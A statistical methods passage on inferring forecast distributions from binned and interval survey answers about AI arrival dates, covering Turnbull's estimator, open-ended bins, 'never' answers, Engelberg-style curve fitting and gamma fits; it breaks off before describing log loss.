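Suppose three people answer "up to 10 years", "5 to 30 years" and "more than 20 years", written (0, 10], (5, 30] and (20, ∞). In order, the limits are 0 (lower), 5 (lower), 10 (upper), 20 (lower), 30 (upper) and infinity (upper). The innermost intervals are (5, 10] and (20, 30], and each starts with a mass of one half. Of these two intervals, "up to 10 years" covers only (5, 10] and "more than 20 years" covers only (20, 30], so each of those answers is assigned entirely to one interval. "5 to 30 years" covers both and is split equally. Each interval receives 1.5 of the 3 answers, so the masses stay at one half.

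The starting values don't matter here. If the analyst starts with 0.8 on (5, 10] and 0.2 on (20, 30], the mass on (5, 10] falls to 0.6, 0.533 and 0.511 in the first three rounds and converges to 0.5. Turnbull proved that the procedure converges to a maximum likelihood estimate, and it usually does so quickly. In one exceptional case with four answers and three intervals, the estimate puts no mass on the middle interval, but the procedure still has 1/(3 + k) there after k rounds, or about 1% after 100 rounds. When all respondents face the same bins, the innermost intervals are the bins themselves, and the method returns the share of respondents in each one.

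The best-fitting distribution puts its mass in the innermost intervals because answers overlap most there. A date of 15 years fits only the answer "5 to 30 years", but a date of 25 years fits both that answer and "more than 20 years". Moving mass from 15 to 25 makes the data more probable, so the best-fitting distribution puts none at 15. *Gone with the Record* (2022) proves the general result the same way, by moving mass from one interval to its neighbour.

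This leads to an odd result for open-ended answers. Someone who said "more than 20 years" may have meant 25 years or 2,000, but the estimate places that answer entirely below 30, and F(30) = 1. No evidence supports this. The 30 is another respondent's upper limit, and the likelihood is higher when the estimate puts probability on dates that fit both answers.

The problem doesn't go away in larger samples. If one more person in the invented survey answers "40 to 60 years", the innermost intervals become (0, 10], (10, 20], (40, 50] and (50, 60]. All 40 people who ticked "more than 50 years" move to between 50 and 60 years, and the 30 who ticked "20 to 50" move to between 40 and 50. One answer out of 101 has produced a curve on which the milestone is certain to arrive within 60 years. The widest bounds of Loots and Coolen put the chance that the next respondent has a date beyond 80 years anywhere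 between 0 and 40%, which is a much fairer account of those answers.

Turnbull's estimate also doesn't determine where inside an interval the mass lies. Turnbull describes the curve as horizontal lines separated by gaps, within which it can increase in any way. In the example with three people, F is 0 up to 5 years, one half from 10 to 20 years, and 1 from 30 years on. At 7 years, it could be anything from 0 to one half. Software often draws a smooth or stepped line across these gaps, but the shape of that line is arbitrary.

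All of this assumes that the limits don't depend on the date the respondent has in mind, except that the date lies between them. Loots and Coolen call this the standard assumption. A printed form satisfies it because the organiser chose the edges in advance. So does an interviewer who asks everyone whether AI will exist in 2060. But someone who volunteers "not before 2080" has chosen 2080 because of what they believe, and people who expect AI late may also speak more vaguely than people who expect it soon. The estimate is therefore poorly supported for public statements, even where its intervals are narrow.

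### Replacing a bin with its midpoint

Many analysts avoid these difficulties by replacing each range with its midpoint. In the invented survey, the median respondent is in the "20 to 50 years" bin, so the midpoint method gives a median of 35. Linear interpolation, which spreads the 30 people in the bin evenly over its 30 years, gives

20 + 30 × (0.50 − 0.30)/(0.60 − 0.30) = 40 years

Both values fit the answers equally well. On a logarithmic scale, where 20 to 40 years is as large a step as 10 to 20, the same two calculations give 32 and 37.

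The mean is even more arbitrary, because the analyst must invent a value for "more than 50 years". If every other bin is set to its midpoint, a value of 60 gives a mean of 38 years, 75 gives 44 and 100 gives 54. Using midpoints causes less error when bins are narrow and closed, as most SPF bins are.

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) compares 95 published predictions of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, and where the predictor had given a range, he took its midpoint and rounded down. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or an end date. AI Impacts observes that midpoint coding could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

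AI Impacts' reading of its shorter, corrected list gave a median of 2033 for the lower limits and 2037 for the upper limits, compared with 2030 under Armstrong and Sotala's coding. The mean moved from 2046 to 2067. A claim that expectations had shifted by five years would depend on such differences, but Armstrong and Sotala's broad conclusion that experts disagree widely doesn't, because predictions were often 50 years apart.

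### Round years

A respondent who writes "2050" may mean "around the middle of the century" rather than that exact year. Statisticians call the piling up of answers on favoured values *heaping*. *Coarsening-adjusted estimators for finite-population indicators* (2026) credits Heitjan and Rubin (1991) with a framework that treats rounding, heaping, grouping and censoring as forms of the same problem, in which the analyst sees only a set of possible values.

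Round numbers are common in the ESPAI answers. Adamczewski lists the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of the number of years that respondents gave for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of full automation of labor. Eight of these nine values are multiples of 10, including 100, 200 and 500 years, and the ninth is 35.

Which numbers count as round depends on the unit people think in. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) found that software developers' estimates of how long tasks would take peaked at 10, 15, 20 and 30 hours, but had larger peaks at 7, 14, 21 and 28 hours, which are whole seven-hour working days. People forecasting AI may likewise think in calendar years or in years from now. In 2023, "2050" was 27 years away and "in 30 years" meant 2053, so two people with the same rough belief can give different dates if one is asked for a year and the other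 for a number of years.

Heaping makes the curve look more precise than it is. Suppose 15 of 100 respondents write "2050". Taken literally, their answers make F jump by 15 percentage points in that year. If each of them meant some date between 2045 and 2055, F(2050) is uncertain by the same 15 points. An analyst can use these ranges in Turnbull's method but has to choose their width. Manski and Molinari (2010), whose work Bassetti and colleagues cite, inferred each person's rounding habits from the pattern of their answers to other questions. Someone who writes 2047 elsewhere probably means 2050 fairly exactly, whereas someone whose answers all end in zero is probably rounding.

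Rounding makes F uncertain even at the bin edges. If 10 of the people who ticked "10 to 20 years" and 10 of those who ticked "20 to 50" had "about 20 years" in mind, F(20) could be anything from 0.20 to 0.40. Edges at 15 and 35 years would fall between the numbers respondents favour, but survey designers also tend to choose round numbers.

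## Fitting a curve when the last bin has no upper limit

Without assuming a shape for the distribution, an analyst can say only that the invented survey's 90% quantile is more than 50 years away and its mean is at least 28 years. To get a single figure for either, the analyst has to assume that respondents' dates follow a known type of curve and then fit that curve to the answers. This assumption matters most in the last bin, which holds 40 of the 100 respondents.

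### The likelihood of a set of ticks

Suppose that each respondent's date is an independent draw from the same distribution F. The chance that one draw lands in a given bin is F at the bin's upper edge minus F at its lower edge. Multiplying these chances over all 100 respondents gives

L = [F(10)]¹⁰ × [F(20) − F(10)]²⁰ × [F(50) − F(20)]³⁰ × [1 − F(50)]⁴⁰

Statisticians call this the *multinomial likelihood*, and *Estimation and inference for area-wise spatial income distributions from grouped data* (2019) uses it for counts of people in income brackets. The exponents are the numbers of people in each bin. The first factor is F(10) because nobody can expect the milestone before today, so F(0) = 0. The last factor comes from the same rule with an upper edge at infinity, where F = 1. *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) writes it as a separate term, the probability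 of exceeding the last boundary. This factor depends only on the total probability beyond 50 years, so it is the same whether that probability is at 51 years or 5,000.

Some older articles also include a constant that counts the ways of arranging respondents among the bins. Von Hippel, Hunter and Drown (2017) point out in *Better estimates from binned income data* that this constant has no effect on which curve fits best. F can only describe the spread of predictions between respondents here, because each person ticked one bin.

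The four shares add up to 1, so they give three independent numbers, F(10), F(20) and F(50). Any curve that passes through all three points maximizes L. A family with two adjustable parameters usually can't pass through all three, which leaves one number for checking the fit. Economists typically fit incomes with families that have two to four parameters. With four parameters and only three numbers, the best fit is not unique.

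### Three families fitted to the same answers

The lognormal, Weibull and log-logistic distributions are common choices for quantities that can't be negative. Each has two parameters, and in each some transformation of F is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time:

| Family | F(t) | Transformation that gives a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | Φ⁻¹(F) |
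| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ) | ln(−ln(1 − F)) |
| Log-logistic | 1/(1 + (α/t)ᵝ) | ln(F/(1 − F)) |

Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. To fit a family, an analyst can transform the three known values of F and fit an equally weighted least-squares line to them against ln t. For the Weibull, the transformed values are −2.25, −1.03 and −0.09 at ln t = 2.30, 3.00 and 3.91. The fitted line has slope k = 1.33 and crosses zero at λ = 50.2 years. The same procedure gives μ = 3.62 and σ = 1.05 for the lognormal, and α = 37.3 and β = 1.60 for the log-logistic.

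| Quantity | Known from the answers | Lognormal | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F(10) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| F(20) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| F(30) | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| F(50) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Median (years) | 20 to 50 | 37 | 38 | 37 |
| F(100) | At least 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 90% quantile (years) | More than 50 | 144 | 94 | 147 |
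| Share beyond 200 years | At most 40% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 6.3% |
| Mean (years) | At least 28 | 65 | 46 | 79 |
| Standard deviation (years) | No upper bound | 93 | 35 | Infinite |

The three curves are nearly the same up to 50 years. Their medians are within a year of each other, and they differ by two or three percentage points at 30 years, where the answers alone are consistent with a 30-point range of values. Beyond 50 years the curves diverge quickly. The Weibull implies that one respondent in 500 has a date more than 200 years away, while the log-logistic implies one in 16. The log-logistic also has an infinite standard deviation, because its β is 2 or less, which makes its upper tail shrink too slowly.

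Agreement between the medians is only partly reassuring, because all three families have a single smooth hump and so share an assumption about how dates are spread within a bin.

Maximising L gives slightly different curves because it accounts for how many people are in each bin. The lognormal then has a median of 37 years, a 90% quantile of 148 and a mean of 67. The corresponding figures are 39, 105 and 50 for the Weibull, and 37, 156 and 86 for the log-logistic. Changing the fitting method moves the 90% quantile by 4 to 11 years, whereas changing the family moves it by up to about 50.

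### What a goodness-of-fit test can detect

The usual test for binned data compares the observed share of answers in each bin with the fitted share:

G² = 2 × Σ (number in bin) × ln(observed share / fitted share)

If the family is correct, G² approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom (three free numbers minus two parameters). The test rejects a family at the 5% level when G² exceeds 3.84. For the maximum-likelihood fits, G² is 0.8 for the lognormal, 1.5 for the log-logistic and 3.3 for the Weibull, so the test rejects none of them.

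The lognormal has the lowest score, but this isn't evidence for the shape of its tail. Any curve that matches the fitted lognormal up to 50 years has the same four fitted shares, and so the same L and G², however it spreads the remaining 39% of the probability beyond that point. A curve on which everyone in the last bin expects the milestone by year 60 scores as well as one on which they all expect it in the year 5000. The Weibull scores worse because it puts too few people between 10 and 20 years and too many between 20 and 50, which has no bearing on what happens after 50.

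A larger survey wouldn't help, because with 1,000 respondents and the same shares, each G² would be ten times as large and the test would reject all three families. Von Hippel, Hunter and Drown report that analysts of income data commonly reject every distribution in the generalised beta family, a large group that includes the three used here. An analyst could then switch to a three-parameter family that passes through all the known points, but several families would do so, each with a different tail, and no degrees of freedom would remain for a test.

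Averaging over families has the same weakness. The Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, would give the three maximum-likelihood curves weights of about 50% for the lognormal, 35% for the log-logistic and 15% for the Weibull. These weights depend only on how well each curve fits at 10, 20 and 50 years, but the analyst would use them to average predictions for years 100 and 200.

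Banks, Glinnan and Komarova (2025), in *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data*, ran into this problem with data on the savings of older households in England. Some households gave an exact figure and others only a range. They fitted a lognormal and a generalised Pareto distribution, filled in the missing amounts from each 500 times, and calculated the Gini coefficient, an index of inequality that runs from 0 to 1. When they capped savings at £300,000, both distributions gave values between 0.756 and 0.764. Bounds that assumed no shape ran from 0.714 to 0.792, so the narrower range came from the method. When they left the top range open, the generalised Pareto had an infinite mean, and the lognormal put the 99.9th percentile at about 8,000 times the median. They treat the uncapped fits as a diagnostic of how far the formula extrapolates, and prefer the capped version for comparisons.

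### Giving the open bin an upper limit

Many analysts close the last bin instead of fitting a tail. The simplest rule makes it twice as wide as the bin next to it. Knüppel and Pavlova (2026), in *Survey design and professional forecasters*, use this rule for the US SPF, following earlier studies. In the invented survey, the neighbouring bin covers 30 years, so the last one would run from 50 to 110 years, with a midpoint of 80.

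Another option is to choose an outer limit directly. A third approach comes from research on incomes, where the top bracket is often something like "$200,000 or more". *Estimation with Binned Data* (2012) describes a Californian school district, Rancho Santa Fe, with nearly half of its households in that bracket, a larger share than the 40% in the invented survey. Economists often assume that incomes in the top two brackets follow a Pareto distribution, in which the share above an amount x falls in proportion to x⁻ᵅ. They estimate α from the numbers of people in the two brackets and their lower limits. For the invented survey,

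α = ln((30 + 40)/40) / ln(50/20) = 0.56/0.92 = 0.61

A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less, so this method gives no usable average date. The 90% quantile is still finite, at 484 years.

von Hippel, Scarpino and Holas (2014), in *Robust estimation of inequality from binned incomes*, found the same failure in small samples of incomes. They proposed replacing the top bracket's mean with its harmonic mean, which is the lower limit multiplied by (1 + 1/α) and is finite for any positive α. Their software also sets α to 1 whenever the estimate is lower. The harmonic mean of the last bin in the invented survey is 132 years, or 100 years with that restriction.

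The next table shows the effect of each rule when every other bin is represented by its midpoint.

| Treatment of "more than 50 years" | Value for the 40 respondents | Mean (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer limit at 100 years | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Twice the neighbour's width | 80 | 46 | 29 |
| Pareto harmonic mean, α at least 1 | 100 | 54 | 39 |
| Outer limit at 200 years | 125 | 64 | 51 |
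| Pareto harmonic mean, α = 0.61 | 132 | 67 | 54 |
| Outer limit at 1,000 years | 525 | 224 | 246 |
| Pareto mean, α = 0.61 | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite |

The interpolated median is 40 years in every row, because it lies below the open bin. The mean and standard deviation depend almost entirely on the rule. Only the Pareto rules estimate the length of the tail from the answers, and they assume that the pattern between 20 and 50 years continues beyond 50.

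Hunter, Drown and von Hippel's method joins the known points of F with lines or smooth curves and adds a tail to the last bin, adjusting the tail to match the true mean if an analyst knows it. In tests on 3,221 US counties, matching a known mean improved estimates of inequality far more than the choice of fitting method did. When nobody knows the mean, the software temporarily sets the last bin's upper limit at twice its lower limit. For the invented survey, that implies an average of 75 years in the last bin. A flat, exponential or Pareto tail with that average then puts the 90% quantile at 88, 85 or 79 years. These figures are close together only because all three tails use the average implied by the temporary limit. AI surveys have no true mean to match, because nobody has published one from a fuller set of answers by the same people.

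### Changing top bins in the economic surveys

The open top bin for inflation in the European Central Bank's SPF has started at 3.5%, 4% and 5% at different times, and at 4.8% since the last quarter of 2024 (Vansteenberghe 2026, *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*). Vansteenberghe closes it at 10.62%, the highest euro-area inflation rate in the period studied, and replaces the three earlier versions with a single bin from 5% to 10.62%, with a midpoint of 7.81%.

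Suppose a forecaster puts 35% on inflation of 4 to 4.5%, 35% on 4.5 to 5%, and 30% on "5% or more". If we assume the top bin is twice as wide as the one below it, it ends at 6%, and the forecaster's mean is 4.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If we assume it ends at 10.62%, the mean is 5.5% and the standard deviation 1.5 points. The variance, which economists often use to measure uncertainty, is then nine times as large, even though the forecaster's answers are the same.

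The choice of upper limit usually had little effect, because hardly any forecasters used the top bin in most years. Many did during the inflation surge of 2022 and 2023, and when a forecast is centred above the top bin's lower edge, its variance depends on where the analyst closes the bin. Vansteenberghe treats the uncertainty measured in those rounds as only an order of magnitude, and drops the last round of 2022 because the average forecast was 5.01%.

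Moving the lower edge of the open bin can change the recorded forecast even when beliefs don't change. Before the 2024 change, a forecaster who was sure of 4.9% inflation would have ticked the 4.5 to 5% bin, and the answer would have been recorded as 4.75%. Afterwards, the same forecaster would have to tick the open bin, which is recorded as 7.71% under Vansteenberghe's rule. The ECB says the closed bins are still half a percentage point wide, but it has also acknowledged that a fall in individual uncertainty "may be due in part to a change in the bins".

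Rules based on a neighbouring bin have a similar problem, because changing the bin widths alters the measured variance of anyone who puts probability in an open bin. In the US SPF, the closed bins for growth were one percentage point wide until 2020, so Knüppel and Pavlova's rule made the open ones two points wide. During the pandemic, the organisers introduced bins that grew wider towards the edges, up to 6 points, which implied an open bin of up to 12 points. They halved most of the widths in 2024.

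A person's point forecast can help to estimate how far an open bin extends. In early 2009, at the depth of the financial crisis, the European survey's lowest bin for growth was "below −1%". All 57 forecasters put some probability in it, and three put 100% there. In an appendix to *Are Professional Forecasters Bayesian?*, Manzan used each person's point forecast to estimate the bin's lower limit. For those who also used neighbouring bins, he fitted a triangular distribution that peaked at the point forecast and ended on the right at the top of the highest bin used. He then chose the left end so that the probability below −1% matched the answer. For the three who used only the open bin, he assumed a symmetric triangle centred on the point forecast and ending at −1%, so a point forecast of −2.5% gave a range from −4% to −1%.

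The method failed when a person's two answers conflicted. One forecaster gave a 50% chance of growth below −1% and a 50% chance of growth between −1% and 2%, with a point forecast of −2.5%. Solving for the left end of the triangle gives −2%, which is to the right of its supposed peak. Manzan instead treated this person's point forecast as a 20% quantile and obtained a left end of −4.75%. In the European data, the adjustments removed an apparent collapse in the precision of forecasters' information in early 2009, but they made little difference in the US survey. A survey that collects a single tick per person has no second answer of this kind.

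### "Never" as a separate share

All of these methods assume that everyone in the last bin has a date in mind. Some respondents may believe that the event will never happen, and no finite date describes their view. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are cured and will never relapse. They use a *cure model*, which *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) traces to Boag (1949) and Berkson and Gage (1952). Applied to a survey, it is

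F(t) = (1 − c) × F₀(t)

where c is the share of respondents who answer "never" and F₀ is the CDF of the dates that the others have in mind. F₀ eventually reaches 1, but F levels off at 1 − c.

Suppose the invented form had included a "never" box, and 15 of the 40 people in the last row had ticked it while the other 25 ticked "more than 50 years". The likelihood would then be c¹⁵ × (1 − c)⁸⁵ multiplied by terms that involve only F₀, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of c would be 0.15, whichever family the analyst chose for the dates.

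The survey now has two medians. Counting each "never" as later than any date, the median respondent is the 50th of 100, and interpolation gives 40 years as before. Among the 85 people who expect the milestone to arrive at some point, the middle one is the 43rd. Half of 85 is 42.5, so interpolation gives a median of

20 + 30 × (42.5 − 30)/30 = 32.5 years

The first figure is the date by which half of all respondents expect the milestone. The second is the typical date among only those who expect it at all. An analyst who deletes the "never" answers without saying so reports the second figure as if it were the first.

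Counting "never" answers as very late dates also distorts the fitted tail. The lognormal fitted to all 100 answers has a 90% quantile of 144 years. The same method applied to the 85 dated answers gives a 90% quantile of 98 years and a median of 30. The tail is longer in the first fit partly because that fit includes people who had no date in mind.

On a form without the box, c could be anything from 0 to 0.40, so interpolation would put the median date among people who expect the milestone between 20 and 40 years. An analyst could try to estimate c from the shape of the curve, as doctors do when relapses stop and the survival curve flattens. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works only if the study lasts long enough for nearly all the uncured patients to relapse. Before then, a patient who is still well may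 be cured or may relapse later, and the data can't show which.

One check for sufficient follow-up divides the estimated share of uncured patients who are still well at the end of the study by the share of all patients who are, with a recommended limit of 0.05. In the invented survey, the last bin edge corresponds to the end of the study. With c = 0.15, 29% of the people with a date in mind put it beyond 50 years, and 40% of all respondents are in the last row. The ratio is 0.74, about 15 times the limit. A visible plateau isn't conclusive either, since *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (2024) warns that judging one by eye can lead researchers to overestimate the cured share. Only a question about "never" can establish c for a survey like this one.

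The AI@50 poll did offer that answer, and 50 of its 123 participants chose it, so c is 0.41. Of the other 73, six expected success within 10 years, a total of nine within 25 and a total of 23 within 50, so even their median lies in the open bin. Straight-line fits to their answers put the median at 117 years for the Weibull, 132 for the log-logistic and 146 for the lognormal.

The date by which half of *all* the participants expected success is much harder to pin down. F can't rise above 0.59, so it reaches 0.50 only when F₀ reaches 0.84. All three curves fit the 2006 poll, but they reach that point at very different times: after about 350 years on the Weibull curve, 720 on the log-logistic and 910 on the lognormal.

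### Extreme answers in surveys about AI

In surveys that ask for years instead of bins, people can type a year such as 10,000 or 1,000,000, and analysts must decide whether it is a real forecast, a way of saying "never" or a joke. Grace and colleagues recoded "never" as a date 100 million years away, which keeps those respondents in the calculation but forces any curve fitted to each one's answers to stretch that far.

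For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024, asking when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. Respondents to the fixed-probabilities version of the question couldn't choose "never", which the team says may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. They also asked everyone how likely it was that such a system would never exist. The median answer was 10% among the researchers and 25% among the public.

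This extra question makes it possible to split the probability left after 2100 between later dates and "never". Researchers who received the fixed-years version gave an average probability of 61% that such a system would exist by 2100, which leaves 39%. The average probability of "never" among all the researchers was 29%, so about 10% remains for later dates. For the public, the same calculation gives 58% by 2100, 37% for "never" and 5% for later dates. The split is approximate because the two averages come from different, though overlapping, groups of respondents. It still suggests that most of the probability beyond the last date on the form belonged to "never". A lognormal or Weibull tail would have spread all of that probability over the centuries after 2100.

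Before fitting curves, Dreksler and colleagues also deleted any forecast of the year 9999 or later, then removed respondents with fewer than three valid answers. Someone who gave 2100 for a 10% chance, 2500 for 50% and 10,000 for 90% would lose the last answer and then be removed, even though the first two are usable. Such a rule mostly removes people who expect late dates, so it tends to make the group's curve too early. Recording the deleted answer as "later than 9999" would keep the person in the sample as a right-censored observation.

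## Reconstructing one person's distribution from a few stated probabilities

A curve fitted to answers in which each respondent ticked one box describes the spread of dates within a group. When each respondent states several probabilities, an analyst can fit a separate curve to each person. But each person supplies only a few points, so most of the fitted distribution depends on the type of curve chosen. The same procedure must also work for hundreds or thousands of very different answers.

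### Triangles and beta curves

Economists usually follow the procedure in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* (Engelberg, Manski and Williams, 2009). The shape of the curve depends on how many bins a forecaster gives a probability above zero.

If a forecaster uses one bin, the curve is an isosceles triangle over that bin. If they use two neighbouring bins, the triangle covers all of the more probable bin and part of the other. Suppose someone puts 30% on inflation of 2 to 3 percent and 70% on 3 to 4 percent. The right end of the triangle is at 4, and the left end is some distance d below 3. In an isosceles triangle with an area of 1 and a base of width w, the area within d of the left end is 2(d/w)², as long as d is no more than half the base. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives d/w = √0.15 = 0.387. Since w = d + 1, d is 0.63,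 and the triangle runs from 2.37 to 4 with its peak at 3.18.

In general, if the bins are [L, M] and [M, R] and the left one has a probability α below one half, the left end is

A = M − (R − M) × √(α/2) / (1 − √(α/2))

When α is above one half, the left end is at L and a mirror-image formula gives the right end.

For three or more bins, Engelberg and colleagues switch to a generalised beta distribution, a flexible curve that lies between two limits l and r:

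F(t) = (1/B(a, b)) × ∫ uᵃ⁻¹(1 − u)ᵇ⁻¹ du, from u = 0 to u = (t − l)/(r − l)

Here a and b control the shape, and the constant B(a, b) makes F reach 1 at r. The limits are the outer edges of the bins the forecaster used. The analyst then chooses a and b to minimise

Σ [F(tₖ) − Pₖ]²

where tₖ is the upper limit of bin k and Pₖ is the forecaster's total probability up to that limit. Both a and b must be greater than 1, which gives the curve a single peak.

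The growth forecaster in Zarnowitz and Lambros had cumulative probabilities of 10%, 50% and 85% at 9, 10 and 11 percent. The best-fitting beta curve gives about 12%, 48% and 87% at those growth rates, with a mean of 10.0 percent and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

Open-ended bins are harder to fit because they have no outer limit. If a forecaster uses one, Engelberg and colleagues estimate the limit as another parameter, keeping it within the most extreme inflation and growth rates in the United States since 1930. With three bins in use, one of them open, the analyst has three parameters (a, b and the limit) but only two points, so many curves may fit perfectly. The result then depends heavily on the bound, and a survey about when a new technology will arrive has no historical record from which to set one.

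Some researchers prefer a simpler curve than the beta. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, fits a normal distribution when a forecaster uses three or more bins. The normal requires fewer choices and gives every value some probability. That suits inflation, which can go up or down, but a normal curve for the arrival of AI would put some probability on dates before today.

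### Bins of unequal width

The triangle formula assumes that the two bins are equally wide. *Extending the Procedure of Engelberg et al. (2009) to Surveys* (Becker, Duersch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with unequal bins from the European Central Bank's survey, where a forecaster gave 30% to growth of 3.5 to 4 percent and 70% to growth of 4 to 6 percent. The original formula puts the left end of the triangle at 2.74 and the right end at 6. This triangle puts about 11% of the probability on growth below 3.5 percent, which the forecaster had ruled out.

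Becker and colleagues instead compare densities, the probability per percentage point. The narrow bin has a density of 0.60 and the wide one 0.35, so the triangle should cover all of the narrow bin. It then runs from 3.5 to 4.79, with a standard deviation of 0.26 points instead of 0.67. Survey designers usually make the outer bins wider than the central ones, so the original formula tends to exaggerate the probability of extreme outcomes.

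The correction doesn't always keep the triangle inside the chosen bins. Suppose a person gives 30% to inflation of 2 to 4 percent and 70% to inflation of 4 to 8 percent. The wider bin has slightly more probability per percentage point, so the right end is fixed at 8. The left end must then be at about 1.5 to match the stated probabilities, although the person ruled out anything below 2. Krüger and Pavlova (2023), in *Quantifying subjective uncertainty in survey expectations*, single out these two probabilities as a case that their own version of the method can't match exactly. They choose which end to fix in a similar way but find the other end numerically.

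For three or more bins, Becker and colleagues recommend fitting the beta curve to densities as well. Krüger and Pavlova still fit it to the cumulative probabilities, which is reasonable because the formula already compares F with the answers at the true bin limits, however far apart they are.

### Answers that use only one or two bins

An answer that uses two bins gives one informative point on the CDF, at the limit the bins share, and an answer that uses one bin gives none. The assumed triangular shape determines the rest of the distribution. This matters little for professional forecasters because few of them answer this way. In the US SPF from 2014 to early 2020, 2% of inflation forecasts used one bin and 14% used two.

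Consumers use only one or two bins much more often. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks about 1,300 people a month for probabilities over ten bins. Krüger and Pavlova found that roughly a third of respondents use only one or two. For inflation over the next year, 13% used one bin and 17% used two. About half used one or two when forecasting their own earnings. Almost 40% of the inflation answers put some probability in an open-ended bin.

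The switch from a triangle to a beta curve also makes the results unstable. Krüger and Pavlova took 15,961 real answers that used two neighbouring closed bins and moved one percentage point of probability into a third bin next to them. An answer of 50% and 50% might become 1%, 49% and 50%. This should hardly affect anyone's measured uncertainty, but when they moved the point to the right, the rank correlation between the old and new standard deviations was only 0.38, so the ordering of people from least to most uncertain changed substantially. Placing each bin's probability at its midpoint gave a correlation of 0.97.

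Their alternative measure of uncertainty needs no curve at all. They call it the *expected ranked probability score* (ERPS), and it is the sum over all bins of

Pₖ × (1 − Pₖ)

The score is zero for someone who puts all their probability in one bin and highest for someone who splits it equally between the two outermost bins. Moving one percentage point into a third bin raises the score by 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, for everyone, so the ordering of respondents doesn't change.

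The score also works when the last bin is open, because it requires no assumption about where that bin ends. Someone who gives 30% to "within 10 years", 10% to "10 to 20", 20% to "20 to 50" and 40% to "more than 50" scores 0.21 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.69, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four bins. But the score uses the order of the bins and ignores their widths, so it treats the step from "within 10" to "10 to 20" as equal to the step from "20 to 50" to "more than 50". It can't be compared between surveys with different bins, and it doesn't give a median or any other date. Krüger and Pavlova recommend it for individual consumers, whose answers are noisy, and consider the Engelberg method more suitable for group averages and perhaps for individual experts.

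### Rounded probabilities

Experts rarely put all their probability in a single bin, but most round their probabilities. Glas and Hartmann (2022), in *Uncertainty measures from partially rounded probabilistic forecast surveys*, studied the US and European surveys of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2017. In 74% to 79% of answers, most of the probabilities were multiples of five.

Rounding can remove low-probability bins from an answer. Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities of 2%, 8%, 40%, 40%, 8% and 2% to six one-point bins, but reports 0%, 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% and 0%. If each bin's probability is placed at its midpoint, the variance falls from 0.81 to 0.65. A beta curve fitted to the rounded answer would end at the outer edges of the four remaining bins and give no probability to outcomes beyond them.

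Glas and Hartmann found that forecasters who round use about four bins on average. Those who don't round typically use about twice as many and report variances about twice as large. They also seem to judge their own uncertainty better. At horizons of a year or more, forecasters' squared errors were usually much larger than their stated variances, but the gap was far smaller among those who didn't round.

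Rounding explains only a small part of this difference. When Glas and Hartmann rounded the unrounded answers to multiples of five, the average variance fell by only 7% to 11%. The people who round probably differ in other ways. In a special survey by the European Central Bank in 2008, 79% of participants said their probabilities came from judgement rather than a formal model, and about the same share of forecasters rounded. Better interpolation between rounded numbers would therefore recover little of the missing variance.

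Rounding and the habits that go with it mainly affect conclusions about how uncertain people are, and affect the means much less. Glas and Hartmann found no clear difference in forecast errors between forecasters who round their probabilities and those who don't.

### The gamma curve in the surveys of AI researchers

The curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each ESPAI respondent's three (year, probability) pairs was a gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times:

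F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ xᵏ⁻¹e⁻ˣ dx, from x = 0 to x = t/θ

The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, the shape k determines its form, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes F approach 1.

Adamczewski points out that a two-parameter curve can match two of a person's points exactly but generally not all three. Changing θ multiplies every date by the same factor, so the ratio between the 50% date and the 10% date depends only on k. Matching those two dates therefore fixes both k and θ, which determine the curve's 90% date regardless of the respondent's own 90% answer.

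A gamma curve fitted to a person's 10% and 50% points sometimes gives nearly the right 90% point. In 2023, the median answers to the three fixed-probabilities questions about HLMI were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person had given all three answers, a gamma curve through the first two points would reach 90% at about 53 years. The estimate can also be far too low. Someone who thinks the milestone will probably come soon, but could take very long if current methods fail, might give 10 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 150 years for 90%. The gamma curve through the first two of these points would reach 90% after only 35 years.

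Which points the curve misses depends on the *loss function*, the formula that the analyst minimises to choose the best fit. For ESPAI, Grace and colleagues minimised the squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities:

Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the stated probability and qᵢ is the fitted one. Under this formula, raising the curve from 90% to 100% at the last point costs at most 0.1² = 0.01. An error at the 50% point can cost up to 0.25. It is therefore often cheapest to match the middle point and one outer point exactly and give up on the other outer point. Adamczewski saw this pattern in the worst fits to the fixed-probabilities answers, where the badly missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one.

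In one of these cases, a respondent put the probability of the event within 150 years at 90%, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. These differ by only 10 percentage points, but the respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's are about 7,000 to 1. Adamczewski calculates the odds ratio as 777. The respondent saw a one in ten chance that the event would take more than 150 years, and the curve leaves almost no chance of that.

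Adamczewski recommends *log loss* instead:

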